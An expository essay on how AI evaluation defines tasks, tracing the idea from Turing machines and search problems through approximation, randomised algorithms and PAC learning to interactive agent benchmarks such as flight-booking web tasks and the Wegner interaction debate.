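# What counts as a task in AI evaluation: from input-output mappings to agent performance

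## What is a task, and what does it take to evaluate a system on one?

In artificial intelligence, a task is a piece of work that someone gives a system, together with a standard for judging whether, or how well, the system did it. Examples include sorting a list, translating a letter, playing draughts and booking a hotel. Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders, described AI as the science of getting machines to do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. In *AI Evaluation*, a survey of how researchers test AI systems, Hernández-Orallo (2016) writes that evaluators mostly check whether machines do particular tasks well and seldom try to measure intelligence itself, a habit he traces to Minsky's description.

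The meaning of "task" has shifted over time. Computer science first treated a task as a mapping from each input to a correct output, which a program either produces or does not. Researchers working on agents, systems that act in an environment and respond to what happens there, described a task by that environment and a measure of how well the agent does in it. Success then became a matter of degree, judged by averages and thresholds. Tests of language models have since moved the same way. According to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, the main test for earlier language models was a prompt, a response and a rule for marking it. Tests that run over many turns, in which the model uses tools and changes its environment, have become increasingly common.

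People usually state tasks informally, as in "deliver parcels promptly when they arrive," an example from *Designing Agents* in the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*. Before anyone can build or test a system for this task, a designer has to decide what counts as a solution, such as whether "promptly" means within an hour or within a day. According to the textbook, the system's output is either answers for a user or actions in the environment. Finding a cheap flight can involve either kind of output.

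### Naming the cheapest flight

Suppose a system receives a table of three flights from Boston to Dallas, at $212, $174 and $198, and has to name the cheapest. The task is to name the cheapest flight in any table of this kind, and an instance is one case, such as these three flights. The performance measure is the rule for scoring an attempt, which can be as simple as 1 for the right flight and 0 for anything else. This is an input-output task because specifying the correct outputs for each input is enough to define it.

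Researchers ran tests much like this in the early 1990s. Boisen and Bates, in *A Practical Methodology for the Evaluation of Spoken Language Systems*, describe how groups in a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA compared systems that answered questions from a fixed database of flights. Software checked each answer against a reference answer. The participants first had to agree on matters such as whether a flight is direct if it stops but nobody changes planes, and whether a snack is a meal. They drew up about 60 rulings, including one on how to interpret "the cheapest fare". A system could also gain credit by returning many facts that were likely to include the right one. The organisers therefore gave each question a minimum and a maximum answer, and a correct reply had to contain everything in the minimum and nothing outside the maximum. Several different replies could pass,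 within limits the organisers set before any system ran.

### Booking it

If the system has to book the flight on a website, it must get the table from the site instead of being given one at the start. *Synapse* (2023), a paper on language models that operate computers, shows the steps on a simulated booking page. The model clicks the departure box, types a city and picks the matching suggestion, then does the same for the destination. It pages through a calendar to the right day, presses search, reads the results and clicks the button that books the chosen flight. The results depend on what the model entered, so a wrong date brings up a different list of prices with a different cheapest flight.

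In this form of task, the system is an agent: it receives observations, such as the current page, and chooses actions, such as a click, which can affect what it observes next. The environment is everything the agent interacts with, including the rules by which it changes. Here, that includes the website and the reservation database behind it. A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions based on what it has observed so far. One attempt from start to finish is a trial, also called an episode. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, a theoretical paper on agent design, treats the performance measure as external to both the agent and the environment, since it defines the problem that the designer has to solve. An environment and a performance measure together make an interactive task.

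An agent's result depends heavily on the measure, as flight searches show. Shi, Karpathy and colleagues built a collection of web tasks in *World of Bits*, and the Farama Foundation's *Environments List*, which documents a later version, gives the scoring rule for its flight searches. An agent that leaves required boxes empty or leaves the page gets −1. Any other agent gets the fraction of the requested details that it entered correctly. With four details to enter, an agent that gets only the date wrong scores 0.75, though a traveller might consider that too high for a search on the wrong date.

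A stricter measure looks only at the outcome, the state of the environment when the trial ends. In Anthropic's example, an agent may say that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. In a case from *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a test of chat assistants with simulated users, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna was helping a traveller get from New York to Florence. It searched the catalogue and named a hotel and a flight as the cheapest matches, but recorded neither. The scoring rule credits only options that the assistant records with a choice action, so Luna received no credit, even though the paper acknowledges in its heading for the case that holding off served the traveller. If the task had been to answer a question about a table, naming the flight would have been enough.

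### What the website changes

With the table, a marker can list the acceptable outputs, but nobody could list every acceptable sequence of clicks on a website, where an agent may fill in the destination first, sort the results or read them all, and go back to correct a date. Sometimes even the acceptable endings are unclear. In *Emergence WebVoyager*, Akkil, Allaham and colleagues (2026) audited WebVoyager, a widely used set of 643 tasks on 15 live sites, including Google Flights and Amazon. The tasks did not confine an agent to the site where it began, so an agent that got stuck could finish the job through a search engine. One instruction told the agent to "book" a highly rated hotel near the Louvre, though the intent was only to find one. An agent that took the word literally would look for a payment form, and two markers could reasonably disagree about its work.

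The website also responds to the system's actions. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), a catalogue of benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), sorts them by whether they involve this kind of interaction. In a non-agentic benchmark, the model goes from prompt to answer in a single pass, while in an agentic one it is expected to interact repeatedly with files, a browser or other tools.

The two kinds of task are also scored differently. *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026) defines both formally. A plain task has a score function S(x, y), which maps the input x and the output y to a number between 0 and 1. An environment task adds a set of states and a rule for how each action changes them, and success depends on the state reached as well as on the final output. Wang adds that some actions cause "goal loss", meaning that the goal was achievable before the action but is not achievable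 afterwards unless the agent can return to an earlier state. A wrong answer about a table can usually be corrected by asking again, but an agent that spends the traveller's whole budget on a non-refundable ticket for the wrong day can no longer buy the right one.

Tasks also differ in whether the same behaviour always gives the same result. The same answer to a question about a fixed table always gets the same mark, but identical clicks on a live website may not. Wang calls an environment deterministic if a given action in a given state always leads to the same next state, as with a fixed database, and stochastic if it contains something the agent cannot predict or reproduce, such as a live web service that times out or returns different results to identical requests. Akkil and colleagues list the agent's geographic location, the time of day and temporary server faults among the reasons two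 runs of the same web test can differ.

Interaction does not by itself introduce chance. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2026) tests web agents on ten simulated sites in which the same action in the same state always produces the same page, and Shi and colleagues stored web traffic so that they could replay a site offline. The remaining variation comes from the agent. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* cannot guarantee exact repeats for the commercial models it tests, because they run on their makers' servers, although their results varied little. A language model that picks its words partly at random can also give two different answers to the question about the table, even though no website is involved.

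### Putting a number on it

Hernández-Orallo writes R(π, μ) for the measured performance of a system π on a task μ. For one reply about one table, R is 1 or 0. Where the system, the task or the measurement involves chance, R varies from trial to trial, so evaluators work with its expected value, E[R(π, μ)], the average over all possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. They can't observe this value directly, but they can estimate it from repeated trials. If an agent books the right flight in 14 trials out of 20, its estimated expected score is 0.7.

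Results can vary by chance even when the agent and the website are both deterministic, because a task may draw a new instance for each trial. *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (Hernández-Orallo, 2015), an earlier paper on the theory of tasks, makes the distribution of instances part of the task. It also points out that an agent that remembers its earlier attempts is not really the same π on each trial, so its average score over ten consecutive trials may not equal its expected score on one.

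An evaluator usually has a whole set of tasks, M, and needs some way to combine the scores. *AI Evaluation* gives three common ones:

- Worst case: Φ_min(π, M) = the smallest E[R(π, μ)] for any task μ in M.
- Best case: Φ_max(π, M) = the largest E[R(π, μ)] for any task μ in M.
- Weighted average: Φ(π, M, p) = Σ p(μ) · E[R(π, μ)], with the sum running over every μ in M. Here p(μ) is the weight of task μ, and the weights add up to 1.

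Akkil and colleagues' results for Operator, an early web agent from OpenAI, vary widely within a single benchmark. The average success rate was 68.6%, but if each website counts as one task, the worst case was about 35% (Booking.com) and the best was 100% (Apple.com, among others). Someone who wants an agent only for hotels should put all the weight on Booking.com and expect a success rate of about 35%. Even a plain average involves a choice of weights. The benchmark has 45 tasks in its search-engine category and 35 for each other site, so an average over all 535 tasks gives search 8.4% of the weight and each other site 6.5%.

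It matters, too, what one takes the minimum over. With single instances, one trial each and only pass or fail as scores, almost any agent has a worst case of 0 and a best case of 1, which is no help to anyone. Over broader groups of tasks the worst case is more useful, since it exposes a system that collects marks on many easy problems and does badly on the hard ones. (It is not the "worst case" of algorithm analysis, which concerns the hardest input of a given size.)

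Averaging scores across tasks also requires that the scores be on comparable scales. If one task is scored from 0 to 1 and another from 0 to 10,000, the second determines the average almost entirely. That may be fine if both scores are in euros, but usually someone has to rescale them. The flight-search scores that run from −1 to 1 would need rescaling before they could be averaged with pass-or-fail booking scores. *Self-Evolving Evaluation Environments for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) puts every task score between 0 and 1 and then takes the plain mean. This gives the scores a common range, but someone still has to judge whether half marks on a flight search are worth as much as half marks on a tax form.

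### Reading the program or watching what it does

All this assumes that an evaluator can find R. White-box evaluation infers it from the program. For example, suppose a short program goes down the table row by row and keeps the lowest price it has met. After each row, the price it holds is the lowest so far, so after the last row it is the lowest in the table. This argument covers every table of every length, which no amount of testing could do. Once correctness is certain, only time and memory are left to score, and the classical theory of computational complexity measures both. Some games can be treated the same way. Hernández-Orallo mentions English draughts, which Jonathan Schaeffer solved, so an analyst can say whether a draughts program plays optimally.

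Black-box evaluation determines R from the system's behaviour alone. The evaluator may have people judge the system, match it against rivals or, very often, run it on a benchmark. Hernández-Orallo thinks this approach is becoming more common because AI systems are now too complex and unpredictable to work out their performance from their code. It seems to be the only practical option for the booking agent, because proving how well the agent performs would require a workable account of both a very large neural network and a website whose code belongs to somebody else.

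A black-box test judges a system by its outputs alone, and on only a sample of the possible inputs. Boisen and Bates, who used such tests on questions about flights, conceded that they can reward a system that gets the right answer for the wrong reason. If every table in the test happens to list flights from cheapest to most expensive, a program can identify the cheapest flight by always naming the top row, without comparing any prices. Larger and more varied tests reduce this risk, and they also reduce noise in the scores. Boisen and Bates estimated that, with 145 questions and an error rate of 45%, two systems had to differ by more than about 8 percentage points before the difference was likely to be significant. The sample can also be biased. Hernández-Orallo observes that research teams often pick the problems on which they test their own methods, and that the selection can be so favourable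 that the average they report is really a best case.

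## How did computer science define a task as a mapping, and where did exactness first give way?

The first tasks that computer science learned to define precisely were ones like finding the cheapest flight in a table. The program gets the whole table at the start, works without further outside contact, then prints a flight and stops. This model of a task goes back to work in pure mathematics that predates electronic computers.

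Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, compared a person calculating on paper to a simple machine. The machine has a finite number of internal states and a tape (the paper) divided into squares, each of which is blank or holds one symbol. It scans one square at a time. Its current state and the symbol on that square determine everything about its next step: what it writes there, whether it moves one square left or right, and which state it enters. Turing called this an automatic machine. He also mentioned "choice machines", which cannot go on past certain points until an outside operator makes a choice, but the paper deals only with the automatic kind. (Whether a task is still a mapping once outsiders can step in halfway later became a dispute of its own.)

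Turing's machines took no input and never finished. They started on a blank tape and printed the digits of a number, such as π, for ever, and his definition of a computable number excluded machines that print only finitely many digits. The input-and-output arrangement came later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines*, the logician Emil Post needed a halting state because he wanted to define what it means to solve a problem, whereas Turing wanted to compute real numbers. Today's standard definitions are in some respects closer to Post's. In them, the tape starts with a finite input, and the output is what the tape holds when the machine halts.

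One of the encyclopedia's examples is a machine that adds two numbers. A row of n + 1 ones stands for the number n, so 0 is written as a single 1, and a 0 on the tape separates the two numbers. For 3 + 4 the tape starts as 1111011111. The machine erases the first 1, moves right to the 0 and replaces it with a 1, which leaves a row of nine ones. It then returns to the left end, erases one more 1 and halts. The eight ones that remain stand for 7. The calculation takes 12 steps.

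*Introduction and Preliminaries*, the opening chapter of a textbook on computational complexity, describes the field's typical problems as ones in which the answer is already implicit in the question and computation only makes it explicit. The machine has everything it needs on its tape before it starts. In other disciplines, according to the chapter, solving a problem may mean looking things up in old records or running a new experiment. A table of fares, for example, is enough to determine the lowest fare in it, but not the fare a website will show after the next click.

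### Decisions, functions and searches

*Computational Tasks and Models*, another textbook chapter, defines two basic types of task. In both, the instances are strings of 0s and 1s, which can encode numbers, tables or maps.

A decision problem is a set S of strings. A program solves the problem if it outputs 1 for every string in S and 0 for every other string. For the problem "Is this number prime?", S is the set of prime numbers, written as strings.

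A search problem specifies a set of valid solutions for each instance. Formally it is a relation R, meaning a set of pairs (x, y) in which y is a valid solution for x. Write R(x) for the set of all valid solutions for x. A program f solves the search problem if, for every x:

- f(x) is a member of R(x), when R(x) has any members;
- f(x) = ⊥, a special symbol for "no solution", when R(x) is empty.

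Suppose the task is to find a nontrivial factor of a number, meaning a factor other than 1 and the number itself. Then R(12) = {2, 3, 4, 6}. Given 12, a program is correct if it prints any of these and wrong if it prints anything else, such as 5 or ⊥. Since 7 has no nontrivial factors, R(7) is empty and the only correct output is ⊥.

If every instance has exactly one valid solution, the relation is a function, and solving the problem means computing that function. Sorting a list of numbers is a function problem. So is listing all the prime factors of 12 in increasing order (2, 2, 3), but finding just one factor is not.

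The general definition of a task as a mapping from inputs to correct outputs has always allowed several correct outputs for one input, although people who describe tasks this way usually have function problems in mind. Agents and chatbots therefore did not introduce that complication. If two flights in the table both cost $174, "name the cheapest flight" has two correct outputs, and a marker who accepts only one has defined the relation incorrectly.

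Each search problem also has a corresponding decision problem, which is to determine whether x has a solution. A program for the search problem can be turned into one for the decision problem by answering 0 if the search prints ⊥ and 1 otherwise. According to *Computational Tasks and Models*, most people would find search problems more natural, but most expositions focus on decision problems, mainly because decision problems are easier to write about.

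The definitions also require infinitely many instances. With only one instance, say 12, the program "print 3" would perfectly solve the factor problem, although it contains no method for finding factors. Any finite list of instances, including every benchmark, has the same weakness, because a program can store the answers.

### Right every time, then fast

Under these definitions, a program fails if it gives even one wrong answer among infinitely many, so the evaluation has to be white-box, with a proof that the program is correct. The proof for the adding machine is short. The tape starts with n + 1 ones and m + 1 ones. The machine erases a one, writes a one and erases another, which leaves an unbroken row of n + m + 1 ones, the tape's representation of n + m.

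That leaves time and memory to compare. By its rules, the machine takes 2n + 6 steps, where n is the first number, and never uses a square beyond the input. It therefore needs 12 steps for 3 + 4 and 14 for 4 + 3. Another machine that always starts from the smaller number might be faster on some inputs and slower on others, so a comparison needs a convention. The usual one is worst-case complexity, which is the largest number of steps that any input of a given length requires.

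*AI and Intro Theory* (2025), a post on Lance Fortnow and Bill Gasarch's blog Computational Complexity, recalls a limit on what can be proved about programs. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can work out what an arbitrary program computes from its text. This mattered less in practice, because people who designed a program well knew how it worked, or at least how it was supposed to work. With neural networks, the post observes, people mostly have only black-box testing.

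A provably correct program can also take too long to run. In the travelling salesman problem, the task is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities. Checking every possible trip is certain to work, but 20 cities already allow about 61 quadrillion of them. This problem is at least as hard as a large family of others called NP, whose solutions are quick to check once found, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length. The P versus NP question is whether every problem in NP is also quick to solve. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) reported on talk of results too dangerous to publish, but *AI and P vs NP problem* (The News International, 2026), published the same day in late November, still described the question as unsolved.

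Fortnow and Gasarch's blog, Computational Complexity, also describes a cartoon from a 1979 textbook in which an employee who can't find a fast algorithm tells the boss that famous computer scientists couldn't either. The implied advice was to give up on such problems. According to the blog, a proof of this kind of hardness is now a reason to try something else, and most of the alternatives give up some exactness.

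### Settling for nearly the best

One possibility is to accept a solution that is provably close to the best one. For a problem where smaller is better, *Approximation Algorithms*, a chapter of an online algorithms text, calls an algorithm A an α-approximation if

A(I) ≤ α · OPT(I) for every instance I,

where A(I) is the cost of the algorithm's solution and OPT(I) is the lowest possible cost. The number α is the approximation ratio. An exact algorithm has α = 1.

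Suppose a city wants cameras at its road junctions so that every street has a camera on at least one end. Computer scientists call this problem vertex cover. Finding the smallest number of cameras is hard in general, but a simple method gets fairly close. It picks any street with no camera at either end, puts cameras at both ends, and repeats until every street has one. The streets it picks never share a junction, so any solution needs at least one camera for each of them. If the method picks k streets, it uses 2k cameras, which is at most twice the minimum, so α = 2.

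On a single road with junctions A, B, C and D and three streets between them, the best solution is two cameras, at B and C. The method finds this solution if it happens to pick street B–C first. If it picks A–B first, it must also pick C–D, and it places four cameras, twice the minimum. The proof does not require knowing the minimum, which may be unknown for a large city.

An approximation problem is still a search problem, but with a relation that accepts more outputs. Each instance has a definite set of acceptable outputs, in this case all the valid camera plans with at most α times the minimum number of cameras, and the guarantee still covers every instance. Approximation doesn't always help, though. *Approximation Algorithms* notes that for some problems the best ratio available grows with the logarithm of the input's size, and according to *Introduction and Preliminaries* even a very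 loose approximation is in many cases as hard to find as the exact answer.

### Allowing a small chance of error

A randomised algorithm makes some of its choices by tossing coins, so it can give different outputs for the same input. It has bounded error if

Pr[A(x) is correct] ≥ 1 − δ for every input x,

where δ is the permitted chance of error and the probability is over the algorithm's own coin tosses. For yes-or-no questions the usual convention is δ = 1/3. That sounds bad, but running the algorithm three times and taking the majority answer already brings the error down to 7/27, or 26%, and further runs reduce it exponentially.

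The Miller–Rabin test for whether an odd number n is prime does much better than that. It draws a random number a between 1 and n − 1 and does a short calculation with powers of a. A prime passes for every a, while a number that isn't prime fails for at least three-quarters of the possible draws. For n = 15, the test divides a⁷ by 15, and 15 passes only if the remainder is 1 or 14. Drawing a = 2 gives 128, with remainder 8, so 15 fails and cannot be prime. Of the 14 possible draws, 15 passes only for a = 1 and a = 14. With ten independent draws, a number that isn't prime has at most a (1/4)¹⁰ chance of passing every time, which is less than one in a million.

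This guarantee also covers each instance separately. There is no number on which the test is usually wrong, and the guarantee requires no assumptions about which numbers people will test. *Introduction, Vertex Cover*, a set of lecture notes, combines the two kinds of slack. It defines a randomised approximation algorithm as one whose solution is within the ratio α with a stated probability, again on any instance.

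### Which instances matter

Average-case analysis gives up the promise about every instance. Mayer, Dal Piccol Sotto and Garcke (2022), in *The Elements of Flexibility for Task-Performing Systems*, set out the two ways of adding up costs side by side. If c(x) is the cost of running a program on input x, and p(x) is the probability that x comes up, then

- worst-case cost = the largest c(x) over all x;
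- average-case cost = E[c(X)] = Σ p(x) · c(x).

Suppose a program looks for a name in an unsorted list of 100 names by reading from the top. In the worst case, it reads all 100. If the name is equally likely to be anywhere, it reads 50.5 on average. If 90% of searches are for the name at the top and the rest are spread evenly over the other names, the average is 6. These three figures differ only in what they assume about which names people search for.

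That dependence is the method's weakness. *Introduction and Preliminaries* describes worst-case analysis as more robust because it avoids a controversial question about which instances are important in practice. But the worst case can also mislead. Problems such as the travelling salesman remain hard in theory, yet according to Fortnow and Gasarch's blog, tools can now solve or closely approximate many of the instances that come up in practice. A delivery company presumably cares more about its own routes than about a map constructed to be difficult.

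In the list example, the program always finds the right name, and only its speed is averaged. But once a task includes a probability distribution over its instances, an evaluator can average correctness too. A program that is wrong on some instances can then still be good if those instances are rare.

### Probably approximately correct

For the tasks described so far, someone could always write down what the correct outputs were, even if finding them was hard, but for many tasks nobody can. One example in *A Theory of the Learnable* (Valiant, 1984) is recognising a table (the furniture), which people can do without being able to explain how. Valiant counted a program as learned if it arose by any means other than explicit programming, and asked which tasks a machine could provably learn in a reasonable number of steps.

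In his set-up, the learner receives examples at random from a distribution D that nature determines and nobody needs to know. It may also be able to ask an oracle, such as a human expert, about particular cases. It then has to produce a program that recognises new cases. The program can't be certain to get them all right, since the learner hasn't seen them all. The modern form of the requirement, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, is

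Pr[error(g) ≤ ε] ≥ 1 − δ,

where g is the program learned and error(g) is the probability that g gets a new case from D wrong. The error ε makes the program approximately correct, and the confidence 1 − δ makes this probable. Valiant's original definition used a single number h for both, with ε = δ = 1/h, though he remarked that two separate parameters would be more precise. It was also stricter in one respect: the learned program could miss genuine cases but could never accept a false one.

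Valiant used an urn of marbles to explain why both tolerances, ε and δ, are needed. Suppose the urn holds S types of marble, and someone wants a sample in which any missing types together make up less than 1% of the urn. By his bound, 2h(S + ln h) draws with h = 100 are enough to succeed with probability above 99%. For ten types, that is about 2,921 draws, however many marbles the urn contains. The tolerance ε allows the sample to miss very rare types, which hardly matter, and δ allows for the small chance that an unrepresentative sample misses a common type.

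A short argument gives the number of examples a learner needs when it chooses from a finite list of possible rules. Suppose a traveller accepts or refuses flights by a fixed rule about ten yes-or-no features, such as whether the flight is direct and whether it leaves before noon. The rule requires, forbids or ignores each feature, so there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible rules. The learner sees m flights with the traveller's verdict on each and picks any rule that agrees with every verdict.

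Call a rule bad if it is wrong about more than a fraction ε of flights. A given bad rule agrees with one random example with probability less than 1 − ε, so it agrees with all m with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is at most e^(−εm). If H is the set of possible rules and |H| is their number, the chance that any bad rule survives is at most |H| · e^(−εm). To get this down to δ, it is enough to have

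m ≥ (1/ε) · (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)).

For an error of at most 5% with 99% confidence, this gives (10.99 + 4.61) / 0.05, which rounds up to 312 examples. Changing one requirement at a time gives the following numbers.

| Features | Possible rules | Error ε | Confidence 1 − δ | Examples that suffice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59,049 | 5% | 99% | 312 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 5% | 99.9% | 358 |
| 10 | 59,049 | 2.5% | 99% | 624 |
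| 20 | about 3.5 billion | 5% | 99% | 532 |

Cutting the risk of a bad result by a factor of ten takes only 46 more examples, but halving the error doubles the number of examples needed. Doubling the number of features also adds surprisingly few examples. With 20 features there are more than a million different kinds of flight, yet the learner needs to see at most 532 flights.

The argument assumes that one of the rules on the list is exactly right. If none of them fits the traveller's real habits, the learner can only hope to find the rule that is wrong least often, and it needs enough examples to measure each rule's error rate. A standard bound is m ≥ (ln |H| + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²), which guarantees, with probability at least 1 − δ, that every rule's error rate on the sample is within ε of its true error rate. With ten features, ε = 5% and 99% confidence, the number of examples rises from 312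 to 3,257.

PAC learning is closer to worst-case analysis than its name suggests. Its guarantee has to hold for every distribution D and every rule on the list, and Hernández-Orallo cites it as a case where worst-case analysis still applies to solvers that are only approximate. But it doesn't guarantee a correct answer for each particular flight. A learner can satisfy the definition and still be wrong about every overnight flight with two changes, if the traveller rarely sees any.

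Having enough examples also doesn't guarantee that a computer can find a good rule among the candidates in a reasonable time. Valiant pointed to cryptography as evidence that it often can't. If a good cipher exists, anyone with the key can easily compute its encoding function, but an attacker can't feasibly learn even an approximation to it from examples.

### From a proof to a test set

Most machine learning in practice has kept the distribution and the examples and dispensed with the proof. In supervised learning, a developer collects inputs together with the outputs they should have, called labels, and fits a program f to them. A loss function ℓ measures how bad an output is. For yes-or-no verdicts it can be 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, and for predicting a fare it might be the square of the difference in dollars. The aim is to make the expected loss small:

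L(f) = E[ℓ(f(x), y)], for a random input x with label y.

Nobody can calculate L(f) without knowing the distribution, so developers estimate it by holding some labelled examples out of the fitting and averaging the loss over them. When the loss is 0 or 1, the program's accuracy is the share of held-out examples it gets right. The examples are held out because a program that memorised 312 flights and their verdicts would score 100% on those flights but might be unable to predict the verdict for any other.

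The bound from the last example explains why this works even for a program that nobody understands. It included the term ln |H| because the learner chose its rule after looking at the examples, and with many rules to choose from, one might fit by luck. A held-out test evaluates a single program that was already fixed, so |H| = 1 and the term disappears. Then 1,060 test examples are enough to estimate the error rate to within 5 percentage points with 99% confidence, whether the program is a three-line rule or a neural network with billions of parameters. But if a research group tries 1,000 programs on the same test set and reports the best score, it is choosing from a list again and needs 2,442 examples for the same assurance. If it keeps adjusting its programs in response to their scores, even that number may be too low.

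This depends on the test examples coming from the same distribution as the cases the program will handle later. The estimate applies to flights like those in the sample, so a traveller who moves from Boston to Nairobi may need a new estimate.

The labels may be unreliable too. Anyone can check the factors of 12 by division, but for a traveller's tastes, or for whether a photograph shows a table, the labels are often the only definition of the task. They may also conflict. If the traveller accepts 80% of flights with a certain set of features and refuses the other 20%, and nothing in the program's input distinguishes the two groups, no program can be expected to exceed 80% accuracy on those flights. The developer therefore has no reason to treat 80% as a failure.

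### A task and a measure

Mitchell's *Machine Learning* (1997) defines learning as improving at a task T, as measured by a performance measure P, through experience E. This is the best-known definition of machine learning, and it doesn't mention correct outputs. In his example, a program learns to play checkers. The measure could be the share of games it wins, and the experience could be games it plays against itself. A program that goes from winning 40% of its games to winning 45% has learned, even if it still plays poorly and nobody knows the right move in any position.

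In the definition of a search problem, the relation R both describes what the program has to do and determines whether it has done it. Mitchell uses separate symbols for the task and the performance measure. Two researchers can agree on the task of playing draughts but disagree about whether to count wins, wins and draws, or only wins against strong opponents. Whether a program has learned may depend on which measure they choose.

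Mayer and colleagues make the performance measure part of the task. They define a task as T = (E, F, t, P), a definition meant to cover factories and living organisms as well as software. E is the set of possible states of the environment (not experience, as in Mitchell's definition). F is the set of feasible states, the ones the system may bring about or has to stay within. The target map t maps each starting state to the state, or sequence of states, that the system should reach. P is the performance measure.

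Mayer and colleagues give the example of throwing a ball into a basket. The spot the player must throw from is an additional requirement, and the wind is part of the environment. P could be the percentage of throws that go in or, more strictly, the percentage that go in without touching the rim. If any of these changes, the player needs more practice, so Mayer and colleagues regard "throwing a ball into a basket" as a family of tasks with a common goal.

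A system performs the task if it stays within F and its own mapping from starting states to final states approximates t "sufficiently well", as measured by P. P can measure the distance between the two mappings, or it can be 1 if the approximation is good enough and 0 otherwise. For many real tasks nobody can write t down, so developers have to use a simulation or a finite number of samples, as training and test data. For booking a flight, F might exclude every state in which the traveller's account is overdrawn, and t would map the first page of the website to a state in which the database contains the right reservation.

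Because t is a function, it assigns a single target to each starting state, whereas the factor problem allowed four right answers for 12. If two flights are equally good, a designer who uses this definition has to choose one as the target and define P leniently enough to credit the other. The definition also includes an environment, but mostly as a place where the task begins and ends. The function t doesn't describe what the website sends back between clicks, which is part of how the system gets from start to finish.

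So computer scientists had given up exactness in several ways while the program still received its input, produced its output and stopped. Valiant's learner could query an oracle while it was learning, but the program it produced answered each case without one. A task can be inexact without being interactive, and the reverse is also true. A program that sorts photographs with 95% accuracy is inexact but interacts with nothing. A draughts program has to respond to its opponent at every move, yet its play can be judged exactly because Schaeffer solved the game.

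## Can a task that unfolds through interaction still be described as a mapping?

A draughts program can't have its whole input before it starts, because its opponent's next move depends on the program's last one. In 1997 Peter Wegner, a computer scientist at Brown University, argued from cases like this that much of modern computing is beyond what Turing machines can do. Cabessa and Villa, in *On Interactively Computable Functions*, quote his claim that "interaction is more powerful than algorithms".

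Wegner's examples included driving home from work and running an airline reservation system. To turn driving into a mapping, someone would have to write down everything the car will meet on the way, give it to a program and get back a complete list of steering and braking commands. But some of that input doesn't exist before the drive, because it depends on what the program does. If the car brakes, for example, the driver behind brakes too. Martin, Magnaudet and Conversy (2022), in *Modelling interactive computing systems*, a survey of the dispute, report a sharper version of the argument by Wegner and his collaborator Dina Goldin, that a function that settled the whole drive in advance would have to predict the future. A controller can avoid the need for such predictions by watching the road through a camera and steering as it goes.

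A bank account is a smaller example of the same difficulty. The correct reply to the message "balance" may be $100 now and $40 an hour later, because someone has withdrawn money. The reply depends on both the message and a hidden state that other people can change at any time.

One of Wegner's examples is a person who can't play chess but takes on two masters at once, with Black against one and White against the other. When the first master opens, the player makes the same move on the second board, waits for the reply and copies it back to the first. Both boards go through the same positions, so the masters are in effect playing each other. The player always scores one point out of two, from a win and a loss or from two draws. A program could do this by repeating its input, without any knowledge of chess.

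Wegner concluded that engineers should specify an interactive system partially, by its modes of use, rather than try to prove it correct in every respect. A reservation system, for example, lets travel agents book for clients, passengers book for themselves, desk staff check tickets and accountants audit payments. It meets its requirements if it supports these uses, even though nobody can describe everything it might do. Engineers can often prove that correct behaviour is possible but not, in general, that incorrect behaviour never occurs, so Wegner also wanted programs to check their results while running. A benchmark that tests a booking agent on a few dozen typical requests is a partial specification of this kind.

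### The critics

In *Principles of Problem Solving* (Computational Complexity, 2006), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow answered a later article by Wegner and Goldin. He granted that Turing's one-tape machine doesn't model interaction. It doesn't model random-access memory or quantum computers either, but it can simulate their computations. Fortnow held that the Church–Turing thesis, the claim that a Turing machine can compute whatever any step-by-step procedure can, requires only this ability to simulate.

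Wegner and Goldin had also appealed to Turing's choice machines, which wait for an outside operator to choose. Fortnow replied that Turing himself had shown how an automatic machine can simulate them. It can work through every possible sequence of choices and so produce every result the operator could have reached, but this does not predict what a particular operator will choose. Wegner later asked Fortnow to write for a series on what computation is. Fortnow recalled in Computational Complexity's *The Enduring Legacy of the Turing Machine* (2011) that he needed no new arguments and just used Turing's words.

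Aaronson was ruder in *The Toaster-Enhanced Turing Machine*, writing that by Wegner's reasoning computer science needs a revolutionary new model with a built-in toaster, because Turing machines can't toast bread. Nobody had claimed that a Turing machine could deal with the outside world without the right attachments, and he considered a communication line just another attachment. He added that theorists had modelled interaction whenever they needed to since the field began, for example in cryptographic protocols and in methods for getting networked computers to agree.

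The University of Edinburgh's *Feedback on Wegner Paper*, a set of notes for students, objects that Wegner neither defined interactive systems formally nor proved that they can do more than algorithms. According to the notes, the distinction depends on what the model includes. Two programs that exchange messages are one closed computation if the model includes both, but if it treats one as the environment, the other becomes an interactive system. An evaluator who runs an agent on a simulated website has both programs, so the trial is in principle a single computation, although the agent sees only one page at a time.

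Some critics called the work wrong, and others called it trivial and already known. In the discussion under Fortnow's 2006 post, Goldin asked how it could be both. Martin and colleagues offer a possible explanation, which is that "more powerful" has two meanings. It can mean that interactive machines compute functions that no Turing machine can, or that interactive models describe more of what goes on. A narrower version of the second claim matters for evaluation, namely that nobody can usefully specify an interactive task by listing its correct outputs. This could be true even if interaction adds no computing power.

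### Does interaction add computing power?

Goldin and colleagues gave Wegner's idea a formal model in *Turing machines, transition systems, and interaction* (2004). Their persistent Turing machine performs an endless series of ordinary computations. Each one starts with an input and ends with an output, and a work tape keeps its contents between computations. For the bank account, three computations might look like this.

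| Work tape before | Input | Output | Work tape after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | balance | 100 | 100 |
| 100 | withdraw 60 | done | 40 |
| 40 | balance | 40 | 40 |

Each row is still an input-output mapping, from memory and message to new memory and reply. The account looked like an exception only because the description of its input left out the memory.

The paper also proves that machines whose work tape doesn't persist, called amnesic machines, are less expressive than persistent ones. For example, an amnesic bank account would always give the same reply to "balance". Goldin and Wegner (1998), in *Persistence as a Form of Interaction*, follow the computer scientist Robin Milner in defining expressiveness by what an observer can detect. An observer can tell a persistent account from an amnesic one, but that doesn't make the persistent account's replies uncomputable.

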